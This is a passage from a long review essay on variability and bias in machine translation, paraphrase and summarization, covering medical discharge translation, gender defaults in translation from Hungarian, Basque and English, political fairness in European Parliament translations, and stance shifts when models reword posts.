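Suppose 90 of 100 errors have a severity of 1 and go unnoticed 10% of the time, while the other ten have a severity of 100 and go unnoticed 60% of the time. Calculated separately for each group, the total harm is 9 + 600 = 609. Multiplying the overall averages instead gives 100 × 10.9 × 0.15, or about 164. This understates the harm by nearly three quarters, because the most severe errors are also the hardest to catch. Briva-Iglesias therefore wants evaluators to weight errors by their clinical consequences and to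 report results separately by language, dialect, accent and task.

Goodman and colleagues, whose examples support the first reply, come close to the second when they discuss regulation. They write that many summarizing tools could escape review by the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of medical devices, because the tools produce general text rather than a prediction or a numerical estimate of disease. But a doctor can ask for a summary of the parts of a patient's history relevant to the risk of heart failure. They think the agency should make clear that such a prompt turns the tool into a medical device, even though the task is still called a summary.

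### When the alternative is no translation

The table above compares each output with a perfect one, but patients often have no access to a perfect translation. This is the strongest argument for judging by use. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* reports that 8% of US residents have limited English and that many hospitals lack care in the patient's language, especially at discharge. Vieira and colleagues cite a survey of health departments in the northwestern United States in which 70.6% had no budget for translation.

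Ricky Odedra, a researcher at Imperial College London, studied a children's emergency department and found that staff did not use professional interpreters at discharge, even when there was a language barrier. Staff and families used gestures, relatives and translation software instead. In many such cases in London, families receive the advice in English.

Suppose a family with little English misunderstands an English dosing sheet half the time, while a machine translation gets the dose wrong once in 50 cases and the family never notices. If each mistake does equal harm, the English sheet does 25 times as much harm as the translation. A hospital that withheld the translation to protect patients would put them at greater risk. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) warns that people can trust machine translation too much where an error would hurt them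 and use it too little where it would help.

The comparison is less one-sided if a wrong translation leads to different kinds of mistakes than no translation does. A family that cannot read the sheet knows it has not understood and may ask a neighbor or ring the hospital, while a family with a fluent but wrong translation has no reason to ask. Waiting an hour for an interpreter may be the better choice when the patient can safely wait, but it may not be in an emergency.

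The comparison also depends on what the software replaces. Mc Donagh (2026), in *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*, reports that the Dublin hospital booked interpreters that many times in 2025, mostly in person and for less than an hour. The hospital now wants software that staff can use immediately when they urgently need to make themselves understood, and in short appointments with quick questions about medical history. The software may replace gestures in urgent cases, but it may replace an interpreter in the appointments, where the argument that the alternative is no translation would no longer apply.

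Briva-Iglesias worries about this kind of substitution. If a hospital adopts software because it works in widely spoken languages, speakers of smaller languages may get worse service than before. Briva-Iglesias therefore proposes explicit quality thresholds below which digital tools should not replace professionals.

Emerson (2026), in *Lost in translation*, is more optimistic and suggests that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. The high stakes make an emergency department a hard test, but misunderstandings are easier to catch there because a doctor and a patient in the same room can repeat a question, point to where it hurts and notice a puzzled face. Someone reading a discharge sheet at home can do none of this, so success in an emergency department would not guarantee success with discharge sheets.

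Some hospitals have tried limiting translation to prepared phrases. Vieira and colleagues describe a phrase-based system at Geneva University Hospitals that guides doctors through simplified questions and their translations. It outperformed Google Translate in quality, user satisfaction and usefulness for diagnosis. In a separate test of a tool with fixed questions for medical emergencies, Spanish- and Chinese-speaking participants preferred it to Google Translate, although the researchers judged neither tool ready for safe use. Narrowing the possible outputs can therefore help, at least when people prepare them for the situation in advance, but it doesn't help a patient who needs to say something that isn't on the list.

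### Where the three views part

The disagreement comes down to four points.

| Point in dispute | Errors are mostly harmless | Small word choices matter | It depends on the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and closeness of candidates | Few, and nearly the same in meaning | Even close ones can lead to different actions | Settles little without the stakes |
| Direction of shifts | Mostly random, so they cancel | Often shared, so they add up | Matters more for public opinion than for one patient |
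| Harm | Small, because most misses are narrow | One word can be enough | Varies by text, language and reader |
| Detection | Comparison with the source exposes errors | Fluent errors escape notice | Depends on whether anyone can and does compare |

Evidence on one point need not settle the others. If the shifts were random, the argument that they accumulate would fail, but an added "fever" could still lead to a wrong diagnosis. If reviewers caught nearly every serious shift, errors could be mostly harmless even when the candidates differed widely in meaning. Low injury rates in hospitals would count against the first reply in medicine, but wouldn't show whether edited posts move public opinion.

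## How many acceptable outputs there are, and whether they mean the same

The first two premises of the case for harmlessness are that a source text allows few acceptable outputs and that these outputs mean nearly the same thing. Researchers can test both by giving several people the same text to translate or reword and comparing the results. The premises are largely independent, because a sentence can have billions of acceptable versions that agree on everything important, or only two that disagree with each other.

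### Five choices in one sentence

Suppose a museum asks a model to reword "Visitors may leave their bags at the desk during the tour." Five parts of the sentence each have three wordings that look plausible.

| Place | Wordings |
|---|---|
| Who | visitors, guests, museumgoers |
| Permission | may, can, should |
| Action | leave, deposit, drop off |
| Where | at the desk, at the counter, at reception |
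| When | during the tour, throughout the tour, for the length of the tour |

The choices multiply, so there are 3⁵ = 243 versions. That is log₂ 243, or about 7.9 bits of choice, so eight yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any version. The real number of acceptable versions is a little lower because some combinations sound odd.

Of the 243 versions, 81 use "should". These wrongly advise a visitor to hand over a bag that she is free to keep and that may contain her medicine. If the museum removed them, 162 versions would remain, and the count in bits would fall only from 7.9 to 7.3. The count is therefore nearly the same whether every version in a set is right or a third are wrong.

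A more useful count would group versions by meaning. Yu and colleagues do this when they define the set of outputs a model considers, since they count only outputs that differ in meaning. Ignoring finer nuances, the museum's sentence then has two versions, a permission and a recommendation. If a model chose evenly among all 243 wordings, its uncertainty would divide as follows:

7.9 bits in total = 0.9 bits (permission or recommendation) + 7.0 bits (wording)

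Most of the choice is harmless, and all of the risk lies in the 0.9 bits.

Yang and colleagues make a similar point about their branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. They imagine a model that splits its probability evenly between two near-synonyms with almost identical continuations. Its branching factor is 2, but its outputs are very similar. A second model gives 99% to one token and 1% to another that leads to a completely different continuation. Its branching factor is only about 1.06, so it seems to have almost no alternatives. But if the rare token turned "may" into "must not", about 100 of every 10,000 notices would forbid what the museum allows.

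### Writing out the acceptable translations

Real sentences offer many more than five choices. For *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) had annotators write as many correct English translations of single sentences as they could, using a tool that combined the parts. For the Spanish *primer ministro*, an annotator would enter "prime minister", "PM", "premier" and "head of government" once, then reuse the group inside longer phrases. The result is a network in which every path from start to finish is a translation.

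The annotators covered 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words each. The table gives the median number of translations per sentence.

| Who built the network | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| One native speaker of the source language, from the original | 770,000 | 100,000 |
| One native English speaker, from a good English translation | 140 million | 170 million |
| One native English speaker who also saw three other translations | 590 million | 7.8 billion |
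| All annotators, networks joined | 21 billion | 26 billion |
| All annotators, with phrases mixed between networks | 210 billion | 850 billion |

Choosing among three options at each of 24 words gives about 280 billion combinations (3²⁴), roughly the number in the last row. So the first premise, taken literally, is false for translation.

Even these networks were incomplete. When Dreyer and Marcu compared them with independent translations by other people, the nearest path differed by 19% of its length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of the differences came from small words that are optional in context, obvious swaps such as "this" for "that", and spelling. The networks also contained some bad English, although at least one of three judges accepted 90% of the paths closest to real translations as grammatical.

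Those judges assessed grammar, while the annotators decided whether the paths meant the same. In one of the paper's illustrations, "close to zero" and "practically zero" count as interchangeable descriptions of an approval rate. Most readers would agree, but a pollster might not. Edmonds and Hirst's point about granularity applies here, because the number of acceptable outputs depends on how small a difference in meaning one is prepared to ignore.

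The number of translations also grew much faster than their variety. Two annotators together produced a median of 47 million translations per Arabic sentence, and all the annotators together produced 21 billion. Yet adding a third annotator changed the distance between the networks and actual translations by no more than 1%. Most of the extra translations must be recombinations of familiar phrases. A defender of the first premise can therefore make a better claim instead, that a source sentence allows few *meanings*.

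### Equivalent wordings and missing information

Whether that version holds depends on why there are several correct outputs. Ott and colleagues say a task has intrinsic uncertainty when one input has several correct outputs, and they distinguish two main sources. One is equivalent wording. A translation can be more or less literal, a sentence can be active or passive, and some languages let a writer drop words such as "the" or "of". The other is underspecification, as when the source does not give a person's gender.

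Only underspecification can force a model to add content. When several wordings are equivalent, a model can choose any of them without asserting anything new. It may pick a near-synonym with an unwanted nuance, but a better word was available. When the source is underspecified, there may be no neutral option. For instance, a Chinese notice can use the same noun for one tenant and for several. If the notice grants a permission, the English version normally has to grant it to "the tenant" or "the tenants", and either choice adds a fact that the Chinese sentence does not contain. A translator can sometimes avoid this by writing "tenant(s)" or adding a note, but few would do so in every sentence.

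This is a problem for the second premise, because both translations are acceptable given only the sentence, yet they give a right to different people. It also weakens the third premise, that anyone can check the output against the source. The Chinese sentence fits both versions, so comparing the texts would not expose a wrong guess. Only the rest of the document, or someone who knows the building, could settle it. If the plural is right in 70% of such notices and a model always chooses the more probable form, it will be wrong in the other 30%, always by extending the permission to too many people.

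Languages differ in how often this happens. Dreyer and Marcu describe Chinese as much more underspecified than Arabic or English, which they think fits the larger gap they found between the Chinese networks and independent translations.

Software may be able to recognize some of these cases. Yu and colleagues compared ambiguous and clear requests from a collection of 1,740 prompts. They drew ten answers to each from five small models and measured how much the answers differed. One version of this measure was higher for the ambiguous requests in all five models. A translation tool could use a similar signal to decide when to ask the user whether the notice means one tenant or several, but the signal would first need testing on translations.

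Ott and colleagues separate both sources from extrinsic uncertainty, which comes from faulty training data. Text collected from the web includes partial translations and translations with added information. In two standard collections, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the training pairs were mostly copies of the source text, so a French "translation" might still be in English. A model that learns from such pairs gives some probability to outputs that no competent reader would accept, even on a narrow task.

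### How far apart translators are

Stahlberg and colleagues propose a simple measure of intrinsic uncertainty for texts that several people have translated or corrected. It uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one version into another:

u = average edit distance between two versions ÷ average length of a version

If everyone writes the same sentence, *u* is zero. Translation from English into German had a higher average *u* than grammatical error correction at every sentence length, a difference that chance would produce less than once in 10,000 tries. In both tasks, *u* rose with sentence length.

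The measure captures differences in form. "Tenants may withhold rent" and "Tenants should withhold rent" differ in one word out of four, so *u* is 0.25. "Tenants may withhold rent" and "Renters are allowed to hold back rent" are six edits apart and have an average length of 5.5 words, so *u* is 1.09. The second pair scores over four times as high as the first, even though only the second pair agrees in meaning.

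Having fewer acceptable outputs does not always make a task safer, as grammar correction shows. "He go to work by bus" has two obvious corrections, "goes" and "went". "Goes" describes a habit, while "went" may describe a single morning. The learner's sentence doesn't show which tense was meant, so the corrector has to guess.

Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023), in *What Comes Next?*, measured meaning as well as form. For pairs of texts that different people had written for the same input, they calculated the overlap in words and in grammatical patterns, and the distance between numerical representations of the meaning. Translation and text simplification (rewriting a sentence in easier words) varied least. Replies in a conversation varied most on all three measures. Stories were close to conversation in words and meaning but close to translation in grammar. When the researchers split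 the writers into two groups, the groups agreed more on the meaning of translations and simplifications than on their form, which supports the second premise.

In one of their examples, ten human translators rendered "reacted cautiously", in an English sentence about companies and hiring, in six different ways. Most mean roughly "with caution" or "with restraint". But *mit Vorsichtsmaßnahmen reagiert* means "reacted with precautionary measures", a meaning the English does not have. Even careful translators can therefore change the meaning, and a set of candidate translations collected from people will contain a few such changes.

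### What models do with the choice

Early neural translation systems spread their probability over a very large number of translations. Ott and colleagues drew 10,000 translations of each sentence from their 2018 model, and together these covered only 24.9% of the probability. In the 2022 translation models of Stahlberg and colleagues, even 1,000 candidates rarely covered half of the probability, whereas their grammar model put 40% on its single best correction. Yet when Giulianelli and colleagues sampled ten translations of "reacted cautiously" from another system of that period, all ten contained *vorsichtig reagiert*. These findings are compatible if the many translations that share the probability differ mostly in small ways.

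Those results are out of date, because chatbots have replaced such systems for many users and preference tuning has further narrowed the range of outputs. Yang and colleagues found the same narrowing in summaries of news articles. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports that the better a model's command of a language, the less diverse its writing in that language. Models' outputs were also more alike in languages with more digital text (a correlation of 0.52), while the similarity of people's writing was almost unrelated to the amount of text (0.02). These associations do not establish that better command of a language causes the narrowing.

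Such narrowing can go unnoticed because standard translation scores, which rate one translation at a time, cannot measure it. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) points out that diversity is not a property of a single translation.

Users can widen the choice again by asking for another version, but this has a drawback. In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 models and GPT-4o-mini translate English into six languages. The model either produced up to 30 independent translations or saw its earlier attempts and had to improve on them each time. Software then picked the best translation from each batch.

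Human annotators found that a second attempt improved the larger Qwen3 model's translations in accuracy, fluency and style. After 30 rounds, the repeatedly reworded translations were more fluent and better in style than the best independent ones, but less accurate. Wu and colleagues suggest that the source text has less influence as the conversation fills up with earlier translations. Even if each rewording is close in meaning to the one before, the last may not mean the same as the original.

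### When different sources get the same translation

Sources with different meanings can also lead to the same output, which loses the distinction between them. Gross, Harel and Kanter (2025), in *Translation Entropy*, measured how often this happens. They replaced one word in an English sentence with each of about 30,000 other tokens in turn, and counted how many of the altered sentences produced exactly the same French translation.

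Some of these collapses are harmless. "Nice" and "nice" should get the same translation, and so should many synonyms. Other collapses are errors. One sentence began with a subtitle-style note about gunshots and a dog groaning, followed by a question about wine. The French translation kept only the question, so about 29,000 tokens could replace "dog" without changing the translation.

To turn such counts into a score, Gross and colleagues repeated the test on 30 sentences for each word and kept the 24 with the fewest replacements. For each replacement *i*, Pᵢ is the share of those sentences in which it left the French unchanged. The word's entropy is

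S = −Σ Pᵢ log₂ Pᵢ

They averaged this over many words, leaving out rare replacements and the most extreme words. For one system, MarianMT, the average was 3.6 from English to French and 9.5 from French to English. A difference between the languages may partly explain this. French *tu* and *vous*, for example, both become "you", so an English reader cannot tell whether the speaker was being familiar or polite.

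The losses also multiply across the words in a sentence, as the choices did in the museum example. In "You are the craziest man I've ever met", one word had 4 replacements that did not change the French translation, and another had 48. Of the 192 combinations of these replacements, 140 also left the translation unchanged.

The score can miss consistent errors. A replacement that works in every sentence has Pᵢ = 1, and since log₂ 1 = 0, it adds nothing to the entropy. Gross and colleagues intend this, because such a word is probably a true synonym. But a system that *always* translated "may" and "should" identically would get the same zero, even though it had erased the difference between them. A low score also doesn't guarantee good translations. From English to French, T5-Base had the lowest entropy of the three systems, but also the lowest score on COMET, a standard measure of translation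 quality.

All three are much smaller than the models behind current chatbots, so the rates may not carry over to them. The problem does not depend on the system, because languages divide up meanings differently. Neither back-translation nor a reader who has only the French can recover a distinction that the French does not make.

### Paraphrase and summarization

Paraphrase belongs close to translation on this scale. Simplification, the nearest task that Giulianelli and colleagues tested, varied about as little as translation. In Dreyer and Marcu's project, the native English speakers, who were in effect paraphrasing, produced far more versions than the people who worked from Arabic or Chinese. That difference may come from the writers' command of English rather than the task, so it does not prove that paraphrase allows more versions. One advantage of paraphrase is that the output can usually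 stay as vague as the source. For example, an English rewording can keep the word "may", while a German translation has to choose one of its meanings.

Summarization is different because a summary must also leave things out. *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies* (2025) describes the set of accepted translations as relatively small and summarization as a more diverse task, though only in a remark about the limits of its method. A simple calculation supports the remark. If an article contains ten facts and a summary has room for three, there are 120 possible selections. With 243 wordings for each fact, that makes 120 × 243³, or about 1.7 billion summaries, not counting different orderings of the facts.

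Which facts a summary includes matters more than how many summaries are possible. For any choice of three facts, 35 of the 120 possible selections share none of them, so two summaries could be accurate in every sentence and tell the reader entirely different things. Real summarizers agree on some of the important facts, so their summaries usually overlap more. But the source does not determine where a summary should stop, and summaries can still differ, as with the hospital summaries that listed different conditions for the same patient.

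| Task | Variety of acceptable outputs | Whether they mean the same |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction | Lowest | Usually, unless the error hides the intended meaning |
| Paraphrase | Many wordings, few meanings | Mostly, since the output can keep the source's ambiguities |
| Translation | Many wordings, few meanings | Mostly, unless the target language requires a missing fact |
| Summarization | Many wordings and many selections | Often not, even when every sentence is accurate |
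| Stories and conversation | Highest | No |

For paraphrase and translation, the first premise holds only if it is about meanings, and the second holds only for sentences where the source supplies everything the output must state. Even for those sentences, the second premise covers only acceptable outputs, and a model may still wrongly choose "should". For summarization, neither premise holds without a further rule about which facts the summary must include.

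## Translation: gender and political wording

Gender bias is the easiest directional bias to test for in translation. When the source doesn't specify a person's gender, the target language often has only two forms, and researchers can count how often a model uses each. Political wording is harder to test because people disagree about which wording is neutral.

### How two options become one

Hungarian uses a single pronoun, *ő*, where English has "he" and "she". *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2020), a study of Google Translate, gives the example *ő egy orvos*, which can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". Without context both translations are correct, and the system has to pick one. *Translate With Care* (2025) names Finnish, Turkish, Persian and Indonesian as other languages whose pronouns cause this problem.

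The Hungarian sentence determines every word of the English translation except the first, so there are two candidates, one starting with "he" and one with "she". Suppose people submit 1,000 such sentences, 600 about men and 400 about women, and a model has learned to give "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40%.

| Rule | Men called "she" | Women called "he" | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw at random, 60 to 40 | 240 | 240 | 480 |
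| Always take the likelier word | 0 | 400 | 400 |

The second rule makes fewer errors, but all of them translate women as men. A developer who looked only at accuracy would prefer it. For nurses, the same rule would probably translate every man as "she". From this arithmetic, we can predict that models will follow the stereotype for each job, but not that they will favor men overall.

### Tests with and without a clue

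The early tests used sentences that reveal a person's gender. Stanovsky and colleagues assembled WinoMT, a test set of 3,888 English sentences, for *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2019). *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) quotes one of them: "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." Here "she" is the developer, so a Spanish translation needs the feminine *la desarrolladora*. Software finds the word for the developer in the translation and checks its gender. The set has about as many women as men, and about as many people in jobs stereotypical for their gender as in unstereotypical ones. According to *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (2020), which extended the test to Czech and Polish, Stanovsky and colleagues found biased predictions in all their experiments.

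A system that ignores the pronoun and makes every housekeeper a woman and every mechanic a man still gets half the sentences right on such a test. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) therefore also uses pairs of sentences that differ only in "he" and "she", and gives credit only when a model gets both right. A further version replaces the pronoun with "they" to show what a model does when it has no clue to the person's gender.

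The study compared how Llama 2 and two models built on it translate from English into Italian. TowerBase is Llama 2 with extra training on text in several languages, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase with further training to follow translation instructions.

| Result | Llama 2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the person is a man | 80.8% | 78.4% | 72.9% |
| Correct when the person is a woman | 23.3% | 22.6% | 52.0% |
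| Both sentences of a pair correct | 13.1% | 12.3% | 36.7% |
| Masculine when there is no clue | 85.3% | 85.6% | 75.2% |

These figures cover two kinds of failure. A masculine translation is wrong when the sentence uses "she". Neither form is wrong when the sentence uses "they", but a model that uses the masculine three times in four is clearly biased toward it. Training on instructions reduced both failures but didn't eliminate them, and it made translations of sentences about men somewhat worse. The accuracy figures are a little too low because the software found no gender in about a tenth of the translations and counted those as errors.

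All three models are small and several years old. Manna and colleagues also show two errors that ChatGPT made in September 2025, when it translated a male housekeeper as the feminine *la governante* and a female farmer as the masculine *il contadino*. Two examples don't establish an error rate, but they show that a widely used chatbot was still making these errors.

### Measurements against the labour market

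Basque has no grammatical gender, and even its personal pronouns are neutral. A translator who puts a Basque sentence about a cashier into Spanish or French usually has to make the cashier a man or a woman. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Google Translate, on 1,827 Basque sentences about people in various occupations. All 15 translated the sentences into Spanish, and 14 also translated them into French. The researchers compared the results with employment figures for the Basque Country.

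Every system favored masculine forms. Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers there, yet around 85% of the Spanish translations used the masculine form, about 24 times men's share of the job. Results were similar for tailors, receptionists, cashiers and hairdressers, who are also mostly women. Nurse was the only occupation that several models consistently translated as feminine.

The correlation between the systems' gender choices in Spanish and the employment figures ranged from 0.07 for a small Llama model to 0.49 for GPT-5. The systems seem to reflect part of the real pattern of who does which job, but shift nearly all of it towards men.

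Two features of the study may exaggerate the lean toward masculine forms. Spanish and French writers conventionally use the masculine for a person of unknown gender, so a masculine noun does not always mean the person is a man. The researchers also ran several models, including Claude, at a temperature of zero, which always selects the most likely word. Feminine forms would probably appear more often at ordinary chatbot settings.

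The study also tested translation from Spanish and English into Basque, which does not require a choice of gender. Most systems did about as well on sentences about women as on sentences about men. The gender bias is therefore strongest where the target language requires information that the source does not contain.

The models' excess of masculine forms probably comes largely from copying how people write. Murillo and colleagues attribute it to the frequency of masculine forms in the training data and their role as the default. Employment figures cannot show that the models do more than copy, because texts may mention male housekeepers far more often than employers hire them. But a model that copied usage exactly would sometimes use the less common form, whereas the rule in the doctor example removes it altogether. The outputs may then become training text. *ConGA* (2026), which also found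 a masculine default in translation from English into Italian, warns that this could increase the imbalance over time.

### What it costs to correct the gender

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, measured how much work the lean creates for the people who have to correct it. They had 88 participants correct Google Translate's translations from English. Each sentence was corrected to refer to a woman or to a man, and no one corrected the same sentence for both. Each row of the table gives the total time taken to correct 250 sentences for each gender.

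| Text and editors | Feminine | Masculine | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, English states the gender | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 36% |
| Italian, a speaker's "I" in a talk | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 76% |
| Italian, gender left open | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 178% |
| Spanish, gender left open | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 81% |
| German, gender left open | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 334% |
| Italian, gender left open, students | 2 h 8 min | 29 min | 330% |

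Professional translators did the editing in every row but the last, where high-school students did it. On average, participants changed 221 of the 250 sentences to make them feminine and 64 to make them masculine. Even when the English stated the gender, the feminine versions took more than a third longer than the masculine ones.

Savoldi and colleagues then estimated the price of about 5,600 words of Italian. If the translator charges by the amount of editing, the feminine version costs €202.63 and the masculine one €177.30. This 14% difference depends on the price bands. The higher rate starts at a score of 10 on the editing measure, and the feminine texts scored 10.92, so slightly less editing would have made the prices equal.

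If the translator charges by the word, the customer pays €177.30 either way. At the average times in the three professional Italian tests, the translator then earns about €116 an hour for masculine texts and €65 for feminine ones.

Every sentence in the study contained at least one word whose gender mattered, as in a CV or a biography, so most other texts would need less extra correction per page. The participants also knew which gender to produce and could read the target language. A woman who cannot read the Italian version of her biography would send it out with the errors uncorrected. In asylum papers, such an error can have legal consequences.

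Developers cannot easily estimate this extra editing work from automatic scores. The gap in BLEU, a measure of word overlap, between feminine and masculine texts correlated only weakly with the gap in editing (−0.19). Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a current language model, so it is uncertain how much of the extra work remains.

### Whose speeches get worse translations

A political lean in translation could be spread over whole speeches, whereas gender is a choice between a few visible forms. In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon (2025) looked for such a lean by checking whether models translate some parties' speeches better than others'. They treated party affiliation as a protected attribute, meaning that, like sex, it should not affect the quality of a service.

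The researchers used debates from the European Parliament, which exist in many official translations. They matched the speeches of 2009 to 2011 sentence by sentence in 21 languages and recorded each speaker's party. They then tested five models, the largest of which was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, on 23,386 sentences from 2011. Each model translated the sentences from each language into the other 20, producing almost ten million translations across 420 language pairs.

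Automatic scores are not comparable across language pairs, so Lerner and Yvon ranked the eight political groups within each pair. The group with the worst translations got 0 points and the group with the best got 7. A model that translated all groups equally well would give each an average of 3.5. The largest model gave these averages on BLEU and on COMET, which also takes the source sentence into account.

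| Group, roughly from left to right | BLEU ranking | COMET ranking |
|---|---|---|
| United Left / Nordic Green Left | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 5.08 | 5.47 |
| Greens / European Free Alliance | 3.81 | 1.06 |
| Liberals | 4.73 | 5.16 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 4.65 | 5.81 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 3.33 | 4.32 |
| Europe of Freedom and Democracy (Eurosceptic) | 3.33 | 3.44 |
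| Members of no group | 2.00 | 2.40 |

The three large mainstream groups did best, while the far left and the members without a group did badly, so the results do not split between left and right. The other four models gave similar rankings. The Greens ranked slightly above the middle on BLEU but next to last on COMET.

Ranks show how consistent a difference is, but not how large it is. A group whose translations were only slightly worse in all 420 pairs would still get 0 points. In the underlying BLEU scores of the largest model, which run from 0 to 100, the far left averaged 24.1 across the 21 target languages and the Socialists 25.5. The gap ranged from 0.5 points in Estonian to 3.2 in Portuguese, and was 1.8 in English. The speaker's language mattered much more than the speaker's party, since translations into English scored 48.7 from Spanish and 33.2 from Lithuanian.

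The cause of the party gap is uncertain. The parties said different things, and some subjects may be harder to translate. Lerner and Yvon controlled for topic using the parliamentary committee linked to each speech, and party still had a separate effect on BLEU scores in 288 of the 420 language pairs and on COMET scores in 411. But two speakers on fisheries can still differ in sarcasm, slang and sentence length. The scores also measure distance from the official translation, so a group would score lower if Parliament's own translators had translated its speeches more freely. Lerner and Yvon say that human judges should confirm the results before anyone acts on them.

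### Lower quality and altered stance

The parliamentary study shows that some groups get somewhat worse translations, but not that models shift the opinions those groups express in any direction. A translation can be worse without changing a politician's position, and one that turns "must" into "should" can still score well on BLEU.

Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026), in *Biases in Translation*, tested stance directly. One of their tools, McNemar's test, compares labels such as "for" and "against" before and after translation. It ignores the texts whose label stays the same and asks whether the others moved mostly one way:

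statistic = (flips to "for" − flips to "against")² ÷ (all flips)

If 60 texts flip to "for" and 40 to "against", the statistic is 400 ÷ 100 = 4, a value that would be reached by chance about one time in 20. If 50 flip each way, the statistic is zero, even though 100 translations now express the wrong stance. The test therefore detects directional bias but not random errors. Shafiabadi and Yvon first checked that their tests responded to deliberately distorted translations, then applied them to twelve multilingual models. No model reliably preserved stance in every language direction tested.

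This is the most direct evidence that translation can shift opinions systematically, but a model fails if it shifts stance in even one language direction, and the shifts need not favor the same side in every direction. Testing many directions also produces some false alarms. With ten directions and a 5% threshold, a model with no lean would fail in at least one about 40% of the time, unless the researchers adjusted the threshold.

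### Contested names and changes of tone

Translators may have to choose between names for territories and wars, much as they do between pronouns. When an Argentine minister speaks of *las Malvinas*, a translator can write "the Malvinas", which still signals the minister's claim to the islands, or "the Falklands", which is the usual English name but changes the minister's stance.

There is little direct evidence on how models handle such terms. *We're Cooked!* (2026), a study of political alignment in recipe translation, summarizes two earlier results. Levit and colleagues found that translations from Hebrew into English leaned left and those from English into Hebrew leaned right, but not consistently across models. Smirnov found that one disputed civil-society document sounded legitimate or illegitimate depending on whether the model translated it from Russian or Ukrainian. A single document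 cannot establish a general pattern, and the Russian and Ukrainian versions may already have differed in connotation. *We're Cooked!* notes that most such work covers one conflict, a few languages or similar models.

Other studies address the question only indirectly. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models answered ten prompts about Taiwan differently in Chinese and English, but a model can answer a question one way and still translate someone else's answer faithfully. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a political questionnaire in its official Spanish and French versions and in DeepL translations. Answers to the official and DeepL versions correlated at 0.93 to 0.97 for nearly every model, so the machine translations preserved most of the questions' meaning. In one case, though, the choice of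 translation reversed a finding, changing the economic difference between a Qwen model's Spanish and French answers from −0.31 to 1.06.

Evidence on tone is also mixed. Hartung, Herygers and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Sentiment Bias in Machine Translation*, compared three translation models in five languages and found shifts in sentiment, but none consistent enough to call a bias. Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025), in *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, found that human and machine translators both adjust emotional wording to what is usual in the target language. Only the machines narrowed the range of meanings, especially in words that express how sure a speaker is. If a machine translated both "I suspect" and "I believe" as "I think", readers could not tell a cautious accusation from a conviction.

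*Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on about 50,000 social media posts that Claude Sonnet translated from English into Polish. The posts had broad moral labels, which can survive even if the tone becomes milder or harsher. *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2026) reports that language models' cultural knowledge can make labels drift more, and that drift depends heavily on how similar the two cultures are.

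### Asking for the right form

Users can often tell a chatbot which form they want. A woman translating her biography can write that the text is about a woman, which should help if the model follows the instruction. But she has to know that the problem exists, and in 2024 Savoldi and colleagues considered that unrealistic for most users. A model may also disregard what she writes, just as TowerInstruct disregarded the pronoun in nearly half of the sentences about women. A user translating a stranger's letter may not know the writer's gender.

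*ETHICA-MT* (Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on translations in which ethical aims conflict. The models mostly defaulted to representing the source faithfully, which suggests that any political lean is not deliberate. When instructed to take another approach, some models did so better than others.

Another solution is to show every form. *FairTranslate* (2025) proposes that a system produce three French versions of "nurse" (*infirmier*, *infirmière* and the inclusive *infirmier.ière*) and use clues in the text to choose among them. This suits a single sentence better than a long document. A letter that mentions five people of unknown gender has 2⁵ = 32 possible versions, even with only masculine and feminine forms, so a practical tool would have to ask about each person once.

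A translator can sometimes avoid choosing a gender. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) gives three neutral Italian versions of "pensioners", which normally becomes the masculine *i pensionati*. One is *le persone in pensione*, "retired people", and another is *chi percepisce una pensione*, "those receiving a pension". There are therefore more than two candidate translations, though the extra ones differ slightly in meaning. For example, a widow on a survivor's pension receives a pension but may not have retired.

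The United Nations uses the name "Falkland Islands (Malvinas)". That works in a report, where the writer wants to take no side. In a translation of the minister's speech, it would replace the partisan name the minister chose with a neutral one.

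## Paraphrase and editing: changes of stance under orders to keep the meaning

A translator sometimes has to add information because the target language requires it. A model that rewords an English post in English rarely needs to, because it can reuse the writer's own words, which already express the right stance. If the model still changes the stance after a user tells it to keep the meaning, the small number of right outputs has not prevented the error.

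Tsirtsis and colleagues tested this on short social media posts. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared models' revisions of essays with the writers' own revisions. Both studies found changes but measured them mainly with software, so the interpretation of their results depends heavily on whether the software responds to meaning or to style.

### Scoring the stance of a post

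Tsirtsis and colleagues tested nine models from five families: Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen. Anyone can download eight of them, and the ninth, GPT-5.6 Luna, is proprietary. The texts came from two public collections that label each text as for or against its topic, and they covered 13 contested topics such as abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. In one task, the models turned a one-sentence argument into a post, and in the other, which is closer to paraphrase, they reworked a finished Twitter post.

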